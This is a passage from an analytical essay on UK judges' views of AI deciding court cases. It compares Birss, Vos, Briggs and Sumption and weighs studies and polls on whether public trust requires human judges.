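Vos also wants people to keep control of final decisions. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) quotes him as saying at the Old Bailey in February that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions". In Edinburgh he said they would surely still be needed for final appeals about people's basic legal rights. He seemed less certain in Sydney, where one of the questions he listed for debate was whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

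In the 2024 Blackstone lecture, Vos had said that requiring consent would serve "no practical purpose", because companies would collect it as routinely as they do for website cookies. That is partly compatible with his 2026 view, because in 2024 he was discussing automated decisions of every kind, whereas in 2026 he had in mind the parties to a lawsuit, who have more reason to read what they are agreeing to. But he also predicts that the parties' agreement will become automatic, which would make it hard to describe as fully informed.

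Suppose a courier cannot work because a driver injured her shoulder. The driver's insurer admits fault, and the court offers her an assessment by a machine today or by a judge in two years. She chooses the machine because she has rent to pay. She will use the system once, while the insurer has used it thousands of times and knows how much it awards for shoulder injuries. She consented mainly because the alternative was so slow. For her to have a real choice, the court would have to offer a judge within a reasonable time and tell her how the system's awards compare with judges' awards. Vos has not explained how courts would do either.

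### The two judges compared

| | Birss | Vos |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI decisions are | AI may become the better decision-maker where there is a great deal of data, but was not "anywhere near that yet" (2024) | "Inevitable" that machines will inform or direct routine decisions (2026) |
| Which cases might come first | Small money claims | Injury damages, share valuations and small disputes |
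| Conditions | A possible appeal to a human judge (2024); legislation (2026) | Informed consent, and legislation after debate (2026) |
| What stays human | Perhaps cases about children and criminal guilt | Final appeals, and the most difficult and consequential cases |
| Legal ground | Ethics and human rights, with no particular right named | Article 6, the entrenched right to a human decision, and possibly a new right |
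| Official documents | Position statement, October 2026 | Guidance for judges, December 2023, issued with other senior judges |

Birss's position statement is official policy, whereas Vos's Edinburgh lecture is one judge's prediction, as Birss's own 2024 speeches were. Readers who compare the statement with the lecture will probably conclude that Birss is cautious and Vos expansive, but that contrast may partly reflect the difference between policy and prediction. Vos also helped to issue the guidance on which the statement builds, and in Manchester he described that guidance as "somewhat cautious".

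The retired Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption thinks AI should never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Neither Birss nor Vos has gone that far. Both think AI may become good enough to decide routine civil cases, but they have suggested a human appeal and would reserve some decisions for people. Wiggin's *AI and justice from a tsunami of claims to robot judges* reports that Lord Briggs has suggested there might be a threshold below which litigants would let AI decide. His idea resembles Birss's about small claims, but adds the litigants' consent, as Vos's does.

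Vos's forecast is firmer than Birss's, and his analysis of rights is much fuller. Timing may explain some of this, because Birss's detailed remarks date from 2024 and Vos's strongest forecasts from 2026, after two more years of progress in AI. They also differ in how they choose the first cases for AI to decide. Vos looks mainly at how mechanical the decision is, while Birss's example depends on the size of the claim. Setting a £3 million award for a brain injury, with fault admitted, might suit AI on Vos's approach, but it would never be a small claim. A £600 dispute over what a builder promised would fit Birss's example, but might not be mechanical enough for Vos.

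The two differ more deeply on how to settle what AI should decide. In a speech in December 2024, Birss treated this as a question of ethics and human rights. In a speech six days earlier, Vos had warned that it might be settled by cost first, while humans went on formally making the decisions. Vos is the more worried of the two. In Sydney he said that the problem he found most difficult was where to draw the line between decisions a machine makes and decisions it only assists, and Birss's official policy depends on that line.

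Vos is also stricter about consent. Under the rule he proposed in Sydney, a customer whose builder sues her for £600 could refuse to let AI decide the case and wait for a judge. Birss did not mention consent when he described his small-claims idea, so AI might decide her case without her consent, and she would then have to appeal.

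## Whether public trust requires human judges

In his March 2024 lecture, Birss gave a reason for keeping human judges that would survive even if machines became good at the job. He sketched it in a few sentences. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The rule of law depends on the public trusting the legal system.
2. The public will trust the legal system only if people remain its key decision makers.
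3. Keeping that trust matters more than anything the courts would gain by letting machines decide.
4. So people should remain the key decision makers, even if machines become able to decide cases.

Birss came close to stating the first step when he called public trust "a critical aspect" of the rule of law and access to justice. He more or less stated the conclusion when he said that people must be at the heart of the system and that we need not do everything we can do. The argument also needs the two steps in between, which he did not state. He probably believed that trust requires human decision makers, because he said immediately afterwards that he could not imagine a legal system without them. But he may have meant that remark as a separate conviction.

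Trust here means people's willingness to rely on the courts and accept their rulings, including rulings against them. An accurate court could still lack trust if the people who lost assumed that someone had rigged the machine. People also put up with things they do not trust. The instalment formula drew little comment, perhaps because few debtors noticed it. Trust is also sometimes undeserved. *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes an American study by Margaret Hagan in which 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 after they used it, although it had invented case citations.

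### How people rate a machine's decision

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with American participants. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The stories varied in whether the decision maker was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

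On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In the second experiment, in March 2021, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain either gap, but both are less than a tenth of the scale's range.

The gap did not clearly grow with the stakes. It was about 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but these differences could easily be due to chance, and it would take a larger study to tell whether people mind machines more in serious cases. The type of case mattered more than who decided it. Participants rated an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence about 4.4 for fairness, and a human who refused the camera refund about 3.6.

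A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised the ratings by about 0.3, and the increase did not clearly differ between human and algorithm. In the bail experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower (4.3) than a human who did not (4.6). The algorithm matched the human's rating only when it offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning and the human offered neither. A machine might therefore compare well with a judge who decides without a hearing and explains little, but not with one who hears the parties and gives clear reasons.

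Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human in the bail case. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about how thoroughly the decision maker had considered the facts 27 per cent, beliefs about whether the decision maker understood John's perspective 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to put his case only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If they are roughly right, much of the distrust concerns the quality of the machine's work and could fade as people see it do well. It may fade slowly, because participants thought the algorithm less accurate even though the story had described it and the human as equally good at predicting risk.

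Neither experiment gave John a right of appeal, so they do not show whether an appeal to a human judge, which Birss and Vos have both suggested, would close the gap. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT.

### A person with the last word

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested an arrangement closer to a human safeguard, in which a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Their 7,651 participants rated decisions made this way, by a human alone, or by an algorithm alone. The arrangement removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions overall, but only part of it among Black liberal participants.

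Having a human make the decision closed the gap, which seems to support Birss, but it did so even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The judge in Vos's example who spends two minutes on each machine-made decision might therefore satisfy the public as well as one who reads every file. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", where token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. The position statement, which aims to maintain public confidence, guards against it by requiring judges to verify every AI output. But if a cursory review satisfies people just as well, the argument for that rule has to be that it helps the courts deserve their trust.

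British people seem harder to satisfy. Sargeant describes two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) about the tribunal that hears appeals over welfare benefits. In one, 1,186 people read about an appeal handled either in the usual way or with AI summarising the documents for the judge. Without AI, 57.9 per cent agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 21.7 per cent with it. In the other, 1,242 people read about an appeal handled either in the usual way or with AI recording and summarising the hearing, and agreement was 23.3 per cent without AI and 14.5 per cent with it. Agreement about the usual process differed so much between the two experiments that only the comparisons within each one mean much.

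A human judge decided the appeal in every version, so keeping a human decision maker was not enough to protect trust. This is awkward for Birss, who would like every judge to have an AI summary. However, many respondents saw the AI as a shortcut, and they might have objected to a judge relying on anyone's summary. In a Kenyan survey that Sargeant also describes, 2,246 people read about rulings informed by a law clerk's analysis and found the rulings about equally legitimate whether the clerk was a human or an AI. A British experiment comparing an AI summary with a judicial assistant's would show how much of the objection is to AI.

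All of these participants were reacting to imaginary cases. Sargeant found no UK study of people whose own cases had involved AI.

### Speed cameras and younger people

Vos doubts that present attitudes will last. At Durham, he recalled a school debate about whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits. Most people there thought the public would never accept them, but it now does. In Edinburgh, he said that young people do not share the "cautious and essentially hostile" reaction that many in his audience of judges might have to machine decisions.

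The speed camera is a good reason not to say that the public will never accept decisions by machines. It is a weaker precedent for machine judges, because a camera supplies evidence, and a driver who denies speeding can still ask a court to decide. Drivers may also accept cameras only because they have no choice. Vos himself expects machine decisions to cause a lot of dissatisfaction unless courts introduce them carefully and by consent.

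Birss cited no polling for his claim about young people. The nearest British figures come from a December 2025 YouGov survey, which asked about AI in general, not courts. It found that 18 per cent of UK adults trusted AI to make decisions or take actions, and 72 per cent would not trust it to act for them without their approval. Younger people were more open to AI, but every generation had concerns about trusting it.

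In The Harris Poll's *Judicial System Sentiment* (2023), 43 per cent of Americans surveyed said they would prefer an AI judge to a human one in a potential court hearing, as did 62 per cent of Millennials. This fits Vos's claim, although Millennials are now roughly 30 to 45, older than the TikTok generation he was describing. One survey also cannot show whether people will keep these views as they get older, or once they have a case of their own.

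Using AI also does not seem to be enough to make people want it in charge. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the latest survey, but Americans still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

Human judges do not guarantee public trust. Gallup's *Britons' Trust in Courts and Police Declines* reports that confidence in the UK's courts fell by 12 percentage points in 2025, to 57 per cent, at a time of record backlogs. This is consistent with Birss's argument, which requires human judges to be necessary for trust, not sufficient. But it complicates that argument, because if delay also damages trust, a machine that cleared the backlog might restore some of the trust lost by replacing human judges.

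### The people who lose

Courts mainly need the trust of people who lose. A builder who wins his claim has little reason to question the court, but the customer has to accept an order to pay him. Vos pointed out at Durham that about half of litigants lose, which makes it hard to measure confidence in machine decisions. According to Scottish Legal News, Lord Sumption thinks people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine.

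The American experiments of 2020 and 2021 support him to some extent, because John lost every time. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a real litigant who lost might resent the machine more than they did. She might also resent it less than she would resent a human judge she suspected of prejudice against her. In a German study by Ludwig and colleagues (2024), which Sargeant also reviews, members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after they learned how unequal human sentences were.

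The 267 Bavarian judges in that study were much more sceptical of AI than the 298 members of the public, and learning about unequal sentences did not change the judges' minds. Senior judges may therefore be unreliable when they predict what the public will accept.

### Briggs and Sumption

Lord Briggs, a serving Supreme Court justice, thinks judges should not decide whether AI should replace them in some or all civil cases. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech in Oxford in May, Briggs (2026) called this a "democratic question". He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims, because AI now lets people draft them almost for free, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund enough judges to hear them.

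Briggs guesses that most taxpayers might let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. He formed this guess in discussions about ten years ago, and thinks the threshold is hard to define and may move. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith similarly sees "definitely scope" for AI to decide matters such as parking disputes. The John Smith experiments give Briggs's guess only weak support, since the gap did not clearly grow with the stakes.

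Unlike the polls, Briggs takes account of taxes and delay. Most people might prefer a human judge if asked, then change their answer on hearing how much it would add to their taxes or how long they would wait. But a democratic choice could be unfair to the people it affects most, because most voters have no case before the courts and might choose cheap machine decisions for those who do.

Briggs also wants complete openness about how far AI is assisting or replacing judges. He asks whether a litigant really gets a human judge if the judge only approves an AI's plan and reviews its draft. Openness is the obvious remedy for human-washing, because people cannot object to a token review they don't know about. Openness may somewhat reduce trust in the courts, judging by the British reaction to AI summaries. But if people trust the courts only because they don't know about the AI, they may stop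 trusting them after the first news story about it.

Briggs thinks human judges have a "mainly irreplaceable role" that AI will not equal "any time soon, if ever", and he wants the legal profession to persuade the public of this. Birss thinks AI may become the better decision maker in some cases, so he needs the argument from public trust more than Briggs, who has a simpler reason for not using AI if it can never match judges.

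A prediction about public reaction cannot alone support Sumption's view that AI should never displace human judging, because the public may change its mind. He also argues that judging requires empathy and a moral response to people, and that machines have neither. If he is right, replacing judges would be wrong however popular the machines became. The American participants seem to have cared more about accuracy than about being understood, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what good judging involves.

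### If trust is the main ground

If courts keep human judges mainly to maintain public trust, the bar on AI decisions will last only as long as people trust judges more than AI. Suppose that in ten years people who lose small claims accept a machine's ruling as readily as a judge's. Public trust would then be no reason to keep a judge in those cases, and if people came to trust the machine more, it would be a reason to replace the judge.

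Some people would welcome that result, since the courts exist to serve the public. A more durable bar would need a ground that does not depend on public opinion, such as Sumption's point about empathy or, on Vos's reading, Article 6. Briggs suggests another ground, which is that judges swear an oath and answer to professional standards, whereas a few large companies, mainly American, own the AI platforms and owe the UK no loyalty. That objection would be weaker if the courts ran their own system. Birss has not said what would keep a human judge in a £600 claim if the public no longer wanted one.
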